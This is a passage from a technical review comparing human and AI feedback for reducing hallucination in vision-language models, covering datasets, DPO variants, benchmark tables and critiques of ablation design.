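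These figures are rough. If the two sets of responses were independent, the standard error of the 9.6-point difference between the last two rows would be almost 6 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts. Cropping also matters, since a version of the full method that kept cropping had a rate of 59.6%. The ablation doesn't cover Object HalBench, so it's unclear how much of the fall there, from 50.5% to 12.2%, is due to the corrections.

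Part of that fall may come from less detailed responses. On Object HalBench, RLHF-V had hallucinated objects in 12.2% of its responses, and they made up 7.5% of its object mentions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, had nearly the same rates (13.6% and 7.3%) but mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response. RLHF-V also scored lower than Muffin on the detailed-description part of LLaVA-Bench (75.3 against 79.7), although it scored higher on the conversation part.

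Yu and colleagues tried to get the extra detail by fine-tuning their model to imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but its hallucination rate on MHumanEval rose back to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. They suggest that the descriptions contained more than the model could recognize in the images, so imitating them taught it to guess.

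The corrections may also have weakened the models' tendency to report objects that are typical of a scene but absent from the image. For each of four kinds of scene, Yu and colleagues compared how often models invented objects common to that scene when describing images in general and when describing images of the scene. For living rooms, the rate rose from 25.2% in general to 41.8% in the scene for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 5.5% to 8.0% for RLHF-V. However, RLHF-V's low rates make its increases look small in percentage points. For street scenes, its rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a third.

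The annotators corrected Muffin's answers, so the corrected text is further from what other models would write. By the off-policy argument, those models should benefit less from it. This fits what happened when Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, whose hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. But *MCM-DPO* (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6 on RLHF-V's corrections with a different variant of DPO and reported that the hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 42.6% in relative terms, to 27.9% of responses, with no loss in coverage of the objects in the image. The models, training methods and tests all differ, so these two results aren't enough to tell how well corrections transfer.

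### Corrections compared with rankings

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from corrections than from rankings by replacing their data with the 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF comparisons that concerned hallucination. Training on only 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate on MHumanEval to training on these comparisons. The researchers attribute this to clearer labels and feedback that applies directly to the wrong words.

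This is a large difference, but the two datasets differ in more than the form of feedback. Annotators corrected Muffin's own answers in one and ranked answers from a version of LLaVA in the other. The prompts and annotators were different too. Some of the advantage could come from using the model's own answers or from more careful annotators.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison on a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same annotators, working on the same answers, marked the spans they liked and disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better of two answers. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time. This is close to what both theoretical arguments favor, local edits in the model's own words, except that no annotator checked the rewrites.

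Human judges compared the trained models' answers, and CH-Wang and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Ranked answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and the same answer with one edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and the fully edited answer | 277 | 1612 |
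| Each version and the next, with one edit between them | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next, with one edit between them | 1,303 | 1634 |

With the same number of pairs, the model trained on the best edited set scored 155 points higher than the model trained on the ranked set, which corresponds to winning about 71% of comparisons on the standard Elo scale. The models trained on edited pairs had first been fine-tuned on the fully edited answers, unlike the model trained on rankings. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because a model with only that fine-tuning did no better than the original (1377).

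The advantage of edits over rankings seems real, at least for this task, though the human evaluation used only 40 prompts. It's less clear that the advantage carries over to visual hallucinations. The annotators judged how good an answer was, which is partly a matter of taste, and they hardly ever marked exactly the same spans. They should agree more on visual facts, such as whether a coat is red.

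CH-Wang and colleagues found that plain DPO could ruin the model when the two answers in a pair differed by a single edit, as the work on likelihood displacement would suggest. They therefore trained on all the edited sets with a loss designed for very similar answers.

### Ranking on a larger scale

Zhang and colleagues also used rankings, but with far more data and the broader aim of improving vision-language models in general. Their 30,000 prompts therefore include charts, mathematics, videos and safety tests as well as photographs. Large models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the answers. Annotators scored each answer for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, then ranked the answers and explained their ranking.

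The annotators also wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a prompt were equally poor, and put deliberate errors into one when all were equally good. Both steps turn ties into usable pairs, and the first supplies a correct answer when there is none to rank.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for using human annotators despite the cost. Models miss small visual errors in long answers, and they tend to answer faulty questions as if they were valid. In one example, a geometry question asks for the length of a side without giving enough information to calculate it. GPT-4o, acting as the annotator, ranked highest an answer that calculated a length anyway. The human annotators noticed that the question had no solution.

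A small test gives a better idea of how often this happens than hand-picked examples can. On 170 pairs from the dataset, GPT-4o chose the same answer as the human annotators 74% of the time, and it matched them on every pair for half of the prompts. But the human rankings served as the answer key, so every disagreement counted against GPT-4o. The results also don't fit the claim about long answers very well, since GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95% of the pairs with long answers and only 56% of those with short ones. With about ten prompts in each category, these figures could easily change in a larger test.

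Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique of an answer before scoring it, using the annotators' explanations as examples. On the same test, the reward model got every pair right for 50% of prompts without critiques and for 57% when trained on the annotators' own explanations, which were accurate but brief. It reached 67%, its best result, when trained on explanations that GPT-4o had expanded without adding new claims.

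The reward model then adjusted the DPO training. Instead of a fixed β, each pair has

$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_0\big(1+w(1-e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the better and the worse answer, $\beta_0$ is 0.1, and $w$ and $k$ are both 0.5 by default. A pair with a difference of 2 has a β of 0.13, and the upper limit is 0.15. The aim is for clear-cut pairs to affect training more than close calls.

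The largest gains were in conversation and safety. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the average rate of unsafe behavior fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, and the win rate in a test of realistic conversations rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. The effect on hallucination was much smaller:

| Test | InternVL-1B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | 55.2 → 55.4 | 49.0 → 46.3 | 38.5 → 38.5 |
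| MMHal-Bench, average score | 3.02 → 3.10 | 3.33 → 3.42 | 3.22 → 4.08 |
| Descriptions with an invented object (%) | 38.7 → 37.0 | 42.7 → 42.3 | 44.0 → 41.7 |
| Object mentions that are invented (%) | 8.3 → 7.8 | 9.7 → 9.1 | 8.5 → 7.7 |

As with LLaVA-RLHF, the 7-billion-parameter model's average MMHal-Bench score goes up while its hallucination rate stays the same. In both projects, people ranked whole answers partly on helpfulness, so a more informative answer could be ranked higher even if it was no more accurate. That might explain the pattern. Other possible explanations are that many of the MM-RLHF prompts have little to do with describing photographs, and that the answers came from models much larger than the ones being trained. MM-RLHF's dataset is more than 80 times the size of RLHF-V's, but training on it did not reduce hallucination by a comparable amount.

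### Human labels in more recent work

Few vision-language training studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have collected new human span labels or corrections. Some, such as *MCM-DPO*, reuse old ones. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes M-HalDetect and RLHF-V among its eight data sources, but it generates new answers and uses Gemini 3 Pro to write the span labels. When an answer is already correct, Gemini 3 Pro inserts errors and labels them.

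Other studies train without new human feedback. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) trains on data from the AI-labeled RLAIF-V set. *DA-DPO* (2026) uses 180,000 answer pairs in which one answer was deliberately made worse, either by having a model write it with a weakened view of the image or by having a language model add errors. An exception is *onPanda* (2026), an annotation tool that records human corrections to individual tokens and can handle images.

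This shift doesn't show that AI labels are better. Anyone can download the RLAIF-V set, while new corrections require annotators and a budget.

### The missing comparison

None of the four projects collected AI labels on the same answers and trained a second model on those labels. Their results can show that a model improved after training on human labels, but not that AI labels would have improved it less.

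Zhang and colleagues compared training on human-ranked pairs of answers with training on pairs ranked by various reward models. The human-ranked pairs produced far larger gains, but their answers came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reward models ranked up to eight answers per prompt from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the small model being trained, which sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a hard question every time. In those cases, neither a human nor an AI labeler would have had a good answer to choose. The larger gains may therefore be due to the stronger models' answers rather than the human rankings.

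Comparing results across projects can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the starting models, prompts, training methods and tests also differed. For RLHF-V, a fair test would have required another labeler to rewrite the same 1,400 Muffin answers and a second training run with the same settings. Any difference between the two models beyond chance would then be due to who made the edits.

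## Training studies that used AI labels

Labelers have judged answers at three levels: the whole answer, the sentence or clause, and the single claim. Over time, researchers have mostly moved toward the smaller units and relied less on labelers much stronger than the model being trained. The first studies needed GPT-4V, but by 2024 a model could reduce its own hallucinations with labels it produced itself.

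### Scores for whole answers

In *VLFeedback* (2024), Li, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4V score whole answers, an approach they first described in *Silkie* (2023). They collected 82,400 prompts, including ordinary questions about photographs, medical images, documents and attempts to elicit unsafe answers. At least four models from a pool of twelve answered each prompt. Given the image, GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the researchers marked the one with the higher average rating as preferred and dropped ties. They then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs, about 399,000 in all, and called the resulting model Silkie.

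Averaging the three ratings makes the score a weaker measure of hallucination. An answer rated 3 for faithfulness and 5 on the other two scales beats one rated 4 for faithfulness and 3 and 5 on the others, even though the second is more faithful to the image. The faithfulness ratings may also not be independent of the helpfulness ratings. The two have very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V's assessment of an answer's helpfulness influenced its faithfulness rating.

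GPT-4V also rated its own answers, since it was one of the twelve models. It gave them an average of 4.60 for faithfulness, and no other model averaged more than 3.58. GPT-4V probably was the best model in the pool, but a preference for its own style would produce the same pattern. Still, the ratings contain more information than the identity of the writer. When Li and colleagues ignored the ratings and always made GPT-4V's answer the winner, the trained model's score on MME, a test of general visual ability, fell from 1,439 to 1,210 on the perception part. With the ratings, it rose to 1,540. (Part of the fall came from long answers that ignored the required format.)

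Silkie hallucinated moderately less than Qwen-VL-Chat in measurements that Yu and colleagues made for the RLAIF-V study. It invented objects in 27.1% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat. On MHumanEval, the hallucination rate fell from 61.0% to 54.1%, or by ten responses out of 146. Training on RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections reduced the count by 14 responses, although from a different starting model. Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench averaged 27 words and Qwen-VL-Chat's 22, so shorter answers do not explain the improvement, at least on that benchmark.

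### Labels for sentences and clauses

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which words were wrong. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, therefore labeled each clause separately for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations. ChatGPT, a proprietary model that did not see the image, split every clause into atomic claims about objects, attributes or relations. For "a woman in a red coat sits on a bench", the claims would include "there is a bench", "the coat is red" and "the woman is on the bench". LLaVA 1.5, an openly available model, then compared each claim with the image. If any claim of a given type was false, the clause received an error label for that type.

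Jing and Du used labels on 3,500 examples to train three reward models, one per type of error. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on another 14,000 examples, penalizing it at the end of each faulty clause. The table shows how much each part contributed.

| Version | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
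| Original LLaVA | 22.0 | 76 |
| FGAIF without reinforcement learning | 7.0 | 67 |
| One reward model for whole answers | 7.0 | 60 |
| All three reward models | 6.2 | 36 |
| Without the object model | 6.8 | 56 |
| Without the attribute model | 6.3 | 45 |
| Without the relation model | 6.4 | 44 |

Nearly all of the improvement in descriptions came before any AI feedback. The second row's MMHal-Bench figures match the fine-tuned LLaVA from the LLaVA-RLHF project, so Jing and Du presumably started from that model, which writes much shorter descriptions than the original LLaVA. However, AI feedback made a large difference on MMHal-Bench, about 30 of the 96 questions, and detailed labels did much better there than a single score for the whole answer.

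Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, used proprietary models to train a cheaper labeler. Their method, HSA-DPO, has four steps:

1. GPT-4 and GPT-4V label a small set of answers sentence by sentence. For each error they give a type, a reason and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene). Yu and colleagues put the size of this set at 6,000 descriptions.
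2. The labels train an open model, InternVL, to detect errors and rate their severity.
3. The detector checks a much larger set of answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B then rewrites the faulty ones using the detector's findings, which gives a pair consisting of the rewritten answer and the original.
4. A variant of DPO trains the model on these pairs and takes severity into account.

This pipeline relied on people more than the term "AI feedback" suggests. For the descriptions, GPT-4 worked without the images, using the objects, attributes and positions that human annotators had recorded for Visual Genome, a large collection of labeled photographs.

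The loss for a rewritten answer $y$ and its original $\hat y$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y)-S\,h(\hat y)\,]\big)$$

where $h$ is the log ratio from the DPO formula and $S$ is the average severity per sentence, counting correct sentences as zero. A four-sentence answer with one major error has $S = 0.75$, and one with a single minor error has $S = 0.25$. Plain DPO corresponds to $S = 1$. So unless an answer is full of errors, the weighting actually reduces the pressure against it, and it does this most when the errors are trivial.

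Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested the results on LLaVA-1.5. Hallucination rates here are response-level.

| Version | Object HalBench (%) | AMBER (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, before training | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| Coarse GPT-4V feedback | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Detector and plain DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
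| Detector and severity weighting | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

The detector accounts for most of the improvement. LLaVA-1.5-13B could fix errors that someone pointed out, but it rarely fixed them when it had to find them itself. Severity weighting made only a small difference. The two versions with the lowest hallucination rates also mention fewer of the objects in the image, so they are somewhat less informative. (The abstract reports relative reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the figures in the table imply 89% and 63%.)

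The training helped most with invented objects and wrong numbers, and much less with relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to their data, which contained few relation errors.

### Checking one claim at a time

In the RLAIF-V study, Yu and colleagues used no proprietary models. As in the café example, a labeler checks the claims in several answers by the same model, and the answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, splits the answers into claims and turns these into yes/no questions. It learned both tasks from examples by the larger Llama 3 70B. The team ran four rounds of DPO training with 4,000 prompts each, and the model from one round wrote the answers for the next.

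Suppose that one of the images shows a man in a striped apron slicing bread. Two mugs stand on the counter, and a curtain half hides a cat on the windowsill. The model writes two descriptions with five claims each, and the labeler assigns these probabilities:

| Answer | Claim | *p_yes* | *p_no* | Labeler | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The man is slicing bread | 0.97 | 0.03 | accepts | true |
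| A | The apron is striped | 0.91 | 0.09 | accepts | true |
| A | There are two mugs | 0.62 | 0.38 | accepts | true |
| A | The mugs are on the counter | 0.95 | 0.05 | accepts | true |
| A | A cat is on the windowsill | 0.46 | 0.54 | **rejects** | true |
| B | The man is slicing bread | 0.97 | 0.03 | accepts | true |
| B | The apron is plain | 0.12 | 0.88 | **rejects** | false |
| B | There are three mugs | 0.55 | 0.45 | accepts | false |
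| B | The mugs are on the counter | 0.95 | 0.05 | accepts | true |
| B | A dog is on the floor | 0.08 | 0.92 | **rejects** | false |

Answer A scores −1 and answer B scores −2, so A wins. This is the right result, even though the labeler missed the cat behind the curtain and accepted both "two mugs" and "three mugs", which can't both be true. The method doesn't detect such contradictions because the labeler answers each question separately. The scores also don't reflect how sure the labeler was, so the cat, which it only narrowly rejected, lowers A's score as much as the dog lowers B's. If the labeler had also rejected A's claim about the mugs, the scores would have tied and this pair would have been left out of training.

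Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the percentage of claims rejected instead of the number. The model trained this way had a response-level hallucination rate of 27.1% on Object HalBench, against 13.3% with the count. This may be because adding safe, obvious statements to an answer lowers the percentage without removing any errors.

The improvement depended on splitting the answers into claims. In a smaller experiment, the same labeler gave each answer one overall score, and the trained model hallucinated in 53.1% of its responses, compared with 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5 before this training. With claim-by-claim labels, the rate fell to 20.6%, and human evaluators agreed with far more of the pairs. Training on the same number of pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V had rated, gave a rate of 37.9%. That comparison favors checking claims, but VLFeedback's answers came from a dozen models,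 and many of its prompts have little to do with describing photographs.

### Results of RLAIF-V

Yu and colleagues tested two setups. In the first, LLaVA 1.5 (7 billion parameters) learned from the labels of LLaVA-NeXT, a related model with 34 billion. In the second, OmniLMM (12 billion) labeled its own answers. The first three columns of figures show response-level hallucination rates, and the last shows accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions, all in percent.

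| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B (its labeler) | 12.6 | 53.4 | 34.4 | 81.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 86.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B with RLAIF-V (labeled by itself) | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 83.4 |

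The smaller model hallucinated less than its labeler, by only about six responses out of 300 on Object HalBench but by 13 out of 146 on MHumanEval. The labeler remained better at answering yes/no questions, which is the skill the method uses. The self-labeled model hallucinated in 15 fewer responses than GPT-4V on MHumanEval, though GPT-4V did better on MMHal-Bench.

The pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 and MiniCPM-V, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. This is some evidence against a strict version of the off-policy argument, since neither model had written the answers. However, LLaVA 1.5 had many more errors to remove.

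When in use, a model trained this way can also generate several answers and keep the one with the highest implicit DPO reward. The plain reward tends to favor short answers, so Yu and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens. They tested this by using the 12-billion-parameter model's reward to choose among 64 answers by LLaVA 1.5. The chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples before the correction and 3.9 words longer after it. When the 12-billion-parameter model chose the best of 16 of its own answers, its rate on MHumanEval fell from 35.6% to 29.5%.

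### Why the labeler need not be stronger

It may seem odd that a model can learn from its own labels, since a model that can detect that there is no dog on the floor would presumably not have mentioned one.

Jing and Du argue that checking a claim is easier than writing a description. A model that writes freely is influenced by its own earlier words and by what usually appears in similar scenes. A yes/no question directs it to one detail and needs only a short answer.

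Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs, then asked it whether each object it had invented was in the image. If the model answered no, they deleted the object from the description. This reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were invented from 14.3% to 9.3%.

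These figures imply that the model identified only about two in five of the objects it had invented. The test also asked only about invented objects, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. It shows that a model can recognize some of its own errors when asked, but not that it can reliably tell true claims from false ones.

An imperfect labeler can still produce good pairs, because the method compares totals. Suppose a labeler judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Given two five-claim answers, one with no errors and one with three, it ranks them correctly 97% of the time and the wrong way round only 0.4% of the time, with ties making up the rest. If the second answer has only one error, the ranking is correct 66% of the time, tied 26% and wrong 8%, so 89% of the pairs left after dropping ties are correct.

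The assumption that labeling errors are independent is doubtful. A model that has learned to associate living rooms with clocks may describe a clock that isn't in the image and also confirm it when asked. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the labeler makes every time, and a model that labels its own answers is especially likely to make such errors. In the RLAIF-V experiments, LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate was 33.0% with OmniLMM 12B as the labeler and 20.6% with the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B.

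Finally, the labeler only chooses among answers the student has already written, so the student just has to learn to write its better answers more often, not to see anything new. By contrast, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated more after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it to imitate descriptions by the much stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, and the results got worse as they increased the data from 2,500 descriptions to 10,000. They attribute this to the descriptions mentioning details too fine for LLaVA to see, so that it learned to guess. Yu and colleagues had suggested the same explanation when RLHF-V got worse after imitating GPT-4V.

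Chen and colleagues' own method, OSCAR, has the model generate several possible next sentences and check whether each one mentions absent objects. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst paths. OSCAR also uses human labels, since a complete description earns credit for quality only if all its objects appear in COCO's human annotations.

### Later methods on the same base model

Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5-7B to compare methods, although it is old by the standards of 2026. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) report results for several of these methods, including their own, ViPSy. SENTINEL, from 2025, uses object detectors to check the text. HallusionBench tests whether visual illusions and misleading context cause a model to answer incorrectly, and CV-Bench tests visual skills such as counting and judging distance.

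| Training | Object HalBench, hallucination (%) | AMBER, hallucination (%) | HallusionBench, accuracy (%) | CV-Bench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 61.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35.1 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 13.7 | 47.9 | 59.5 |
| SENTINEL | 5.3 | 13.6 | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 | 64.4 |

RLAIF-V's scores on the last two tests are concerning. Yu and colleagues reported that their training did not harm general ability on the MMStar test, and Nam and Jeong also found no harm there. But CV-Bench accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The model may have lost some visual skill, or it may just have stopped answering in the required format. The other AI-labeled methods show much smaller losses or none, so AI feedback does not inevitably cause this damage.

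ViPSy addresses the problem that several sampled answers may all reflect the same wrong expectations about a scene. The model being trained describes the image several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the original and lists what they have in common. Details that recur across the comparisons are probably real. The model being trained gets this list as a hint and writes eight new descriptions, from which the larger model picks the best and the worst. DPO then trains the model on that pair without the hint.

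Averaged over five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell from 25.2% before training to 3.7% with the full method and 7.1% without the hints. So having a strong model pick the best and worst of LLaVA's own answers achieved more than four fifths of the reduction. Who wrote the answers mattered much more than the hints. When other models wrote them from the same hints, the average was between 11% and 16%, even though those models were stronger.

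The gains are much smaller on newer models. On the same average, ViPSy reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 9.5% to 8.2% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 8.7% to 6.8%. The relative reductions were between 12% and 25% on the four newer models that Nam and Jeong tried, compared with 85% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of the figures in this literature are for LLaVA 1.5, so they probably overstate how much AI feedback would reduce hallucination in a current model.

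### Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can lower its hallucination rate by describing less, and AI feedback can unintentionally reward this. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and gives every word in an answer the same credit. When the reward only penalized hallucination, the share of invented objects fell to 4%, but the share of visible objects that the model mentioned also fell sharply. On another test, the average number of facts in a detailed description fell from 42 to 32 with GRPO, and to 24 with a variant called DAPO.

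Long and colleagues identify two reasons models leave out correct statements. If one invented object lowers the score of a whole answer, the model also learns to avoid the correct statements around it. And if the labels cover only a few kinds of object, most correct statements don't raise the score, so the model isn't penalized for omitting them.

To deal with the second cause, Long and colleagues built a denser set of labels called DOPA, which records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present in each of 5,000 COCO photographs. Qwen3.6-27B made all 800,000 judgments. People checked 30 random images for each kind of object, and whenever they found an error, the team revised the model's instructions, had it label again and drew a new sample. Almost half of the objects appear in fewer than 100 of the photographs, so a random sample of 30 would usually include at most one image containing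 the object. The check would therefore reveal false reports of an object but few missed ones.

For the first cause, they developed SCAPO, which rewards each clause separately:

- A clause that mentions an absent object gets a penalty, even if it also mentions real ones.
- A clause that mentions only real objects gets a reward, which is larger for objects that the answer hasn't mentioned before.
- A clause with no objects gets a small penalty, so the model gains nothing by being vague.

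On AMBER, training mainly made descriptions more complete. The share of visible objects mentioned rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of invented mentions stayed about the same (4.9% before, 4.8% after). On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%. The reward covers only whether objects are present, so it would not penalize a description that calls a green coat red.

For comparison, Long and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary DPO on its own answers, labeled by Qwen3.6-27B. This slightly improved the balance between accuracy and completeness in descriptions, but accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%. Side effects like those of RLAIF-V still occurred with a newer labeler and student.

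Many earlier results are hard to judge because they don't measure how much of the image the trained models still describe. Yu and colleagues tested RLAIF-V only on AMBER's yes/no questions, and Nam and Jeong's comparison of methods leaves out Cover. HSA-DPO reduced coverage much less than it reduced hallucination. In Xiao and colleagues' figures, GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its AMBER descriptions than the HSA-DPO model did (30.7% against 13.4%), but it also mentioned more of the visible objects (67% against 47%).

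### Feedback behind released models

Companies' released models could provide further evidence, but only if their developers disclose where the feedback came from. In their comparison of models, Yu and colleagues list GPT-4V's feedback source as "Unknown" and Qwen-VL-Chat, LLaVA-NeXT and MiniGemini as having no feedback training. OmniLMM had versions with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they used the one without.

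RLAIF-V, a small model trained specifically to avoid hallucination, has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4V on MHumanEval. This result doesn't show that AI feedback works better than human feedback, because GPT-4V may have been trained on either or both.

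## Experiments that exchange one source of feedback for the other

A few experiments keep the student (the model being trained) the same and change its feedback, so they give the most direct evidence on whether human or AI feedback works better. But most of them also change who wrote the answers, which matters a great deal.

### Human and AI pairs on the same prompts

In the RLAIF-V study, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B separately on three sets of pairs, all using prompts from the RLHF-V dataset:

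- The human corrections are RLHF-V's own pairs. A person corrected another model's answer, and the original is the worse answer.
- For the AI pairs, LLaVA 1.5 answered the prompts itself and LLaVA-NeXT checked the claims, as in the rest of the RLAIF-V study.
- The hybrid pairs are the AI pairs with the better answer replaced by RLHF-V's human-corrected one. The worse answer is still LLaVA 1.5's.

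| Training data | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| Human corrections | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| AI pairs | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Hybrid pairs | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 | 83.0 |

The human corrections nearly halved the share of descriptions with an invented object, but the AI pairs reduced it much more. The difference between the two is about 55 descriptions out of 300, far more than the choice of test images could explain. The human corrections and the hybrid pairs differ by only about eight descriptions, which could easily be chance.

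The differences on AMBER's yes/no questions are smaller. The hybrid pairs did not change accuracy but raised the F1 score, which covers the questions whose true answer is "no". The model probably just became more likely to say "no", including when the answer was "yes".

The hybrid pairs are the best evidence against the conclusion that LLaVA-NeXT labels more accurately than people do. They replace an answer that only had fewer rejected claims with one that a person had corrected, and Yu and colleagues say that this improved both the feedback and the answers. If label accuracy had decided the outcome, the hybrid pairs should have beaten the AI pairs, but the hallucination rate with the hybrid pairs was two and a half times as high.

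The experiment also can't measure how accurately people would label LLaVA 1.5's answers, because the annotators saw only other models' answers.

### Whose mistakes the annotators corrected

The original RLHF-V study used 1,400 answers from Muffin, but the dataset its team later released also includes answers from other models. According to Yu and colleagues, 38.7% of the answers came from Muffin, 28.8% from LLaVA 1.0, 14.6% from Zephyr_MM, 13.1% from InstructBLIP and 4.9% from Qwen-VL-Chat, so none came from LLaVA 1.5 7B.

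Yu and colleagues argue that these models make different mistakes from LLaVA 1.5, so correcting those mistakes doesn't help LLaVA 1.5 much. As evidence, they correlate each model's average scores on the eight question categories of MMHal-Bench with LLaVA 1.5's. The correlation is −0.09 for Muffin and −0.08 for LLaVA 1.0, but 0.81 for OmniLMM. OmniLMM's high correlation fits the earlier finding that pairs made from its answers also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5.

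The idea is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each is based on eight numbers, and each number is an average over 12 questions. With so few points, the measured correlation could easily be near zero even if the true one were 0.5. Leaving out the attribute questions, on which LLaVA 1.5 did unusually well, changes LLaVA 1.0's correlation from −0.08 to 0.32. The scores also partly reflect how informative an answer is. Two models with equal scores on counting questions may miscount different things.

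The hybrid pairs are a better test because their worse answers contain LLaVA 1.5's own mistakes. If unfamiliar mistakes were the whole problem, these pairs should have worked much better than the human corrections, but they were only slightly better. However, the two answers in each hybrid pair differ in almost everything, so the pairs lost the main advantage of corrections. That loss may have cancelled out any benefit from the model's own mistakes.

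### Edited text may be recognizable

Yu and colleagues suggest that the hybrid pairs failed because the human-corrected answers introduced shallow patterns, which the model could learn instead of the facts. These patterns are the shallow bias $Y_s$ from the RLHF-V study's own argument for corrections.

If the human-corrected answers tend to begin with "The picture shows" and LLaVA's own answers with "The image features", training could raise the log ratio of the better answers by 10 and lower that of the worse ones by 10 through this difference in wording alone. With β = 0.1, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.13 and each pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12, so most of the training signal would be gone before the model had learned anything about the image. Length could have a similar effect, because RLAIF-V balances the lengths of the two answers and replacing one of them may undo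 this.

In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this explanation, although they ran the experiment for another purpose. They trained a separate LLaVA-1.5-7B reward model on each of several preference datasets. They then measured how often each model chose the preferred answer in unseen pairs from its own dataset and from the others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

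Four of the datasets are useful here: RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, HA-DPO, which contains GPT-4's corrections, and POVID, which adds errors to correct answers.

| Trained on | Tested on HA-DPO (%) | RLHF-V (%) | POVID (%) | RLAIF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO (AI corrections) | 93.5 | 81.1 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 82.0 | 94.7 | 30.7 | 48.7 |
| POVID (errors added) | 32.5 | 30.6 | 99.5 | 52.5 |
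| RLAIF-V (AI-ranked samples) | 69.5 | 49.5 | 77.6 | 68.1 |

A reward model trained on human corrections correctly judged 82% of GPT-4's corrections, and one trained on GPT-4's corrections had almost the same accuracy on human corrections. So the two kinds of correction have a lot in common.

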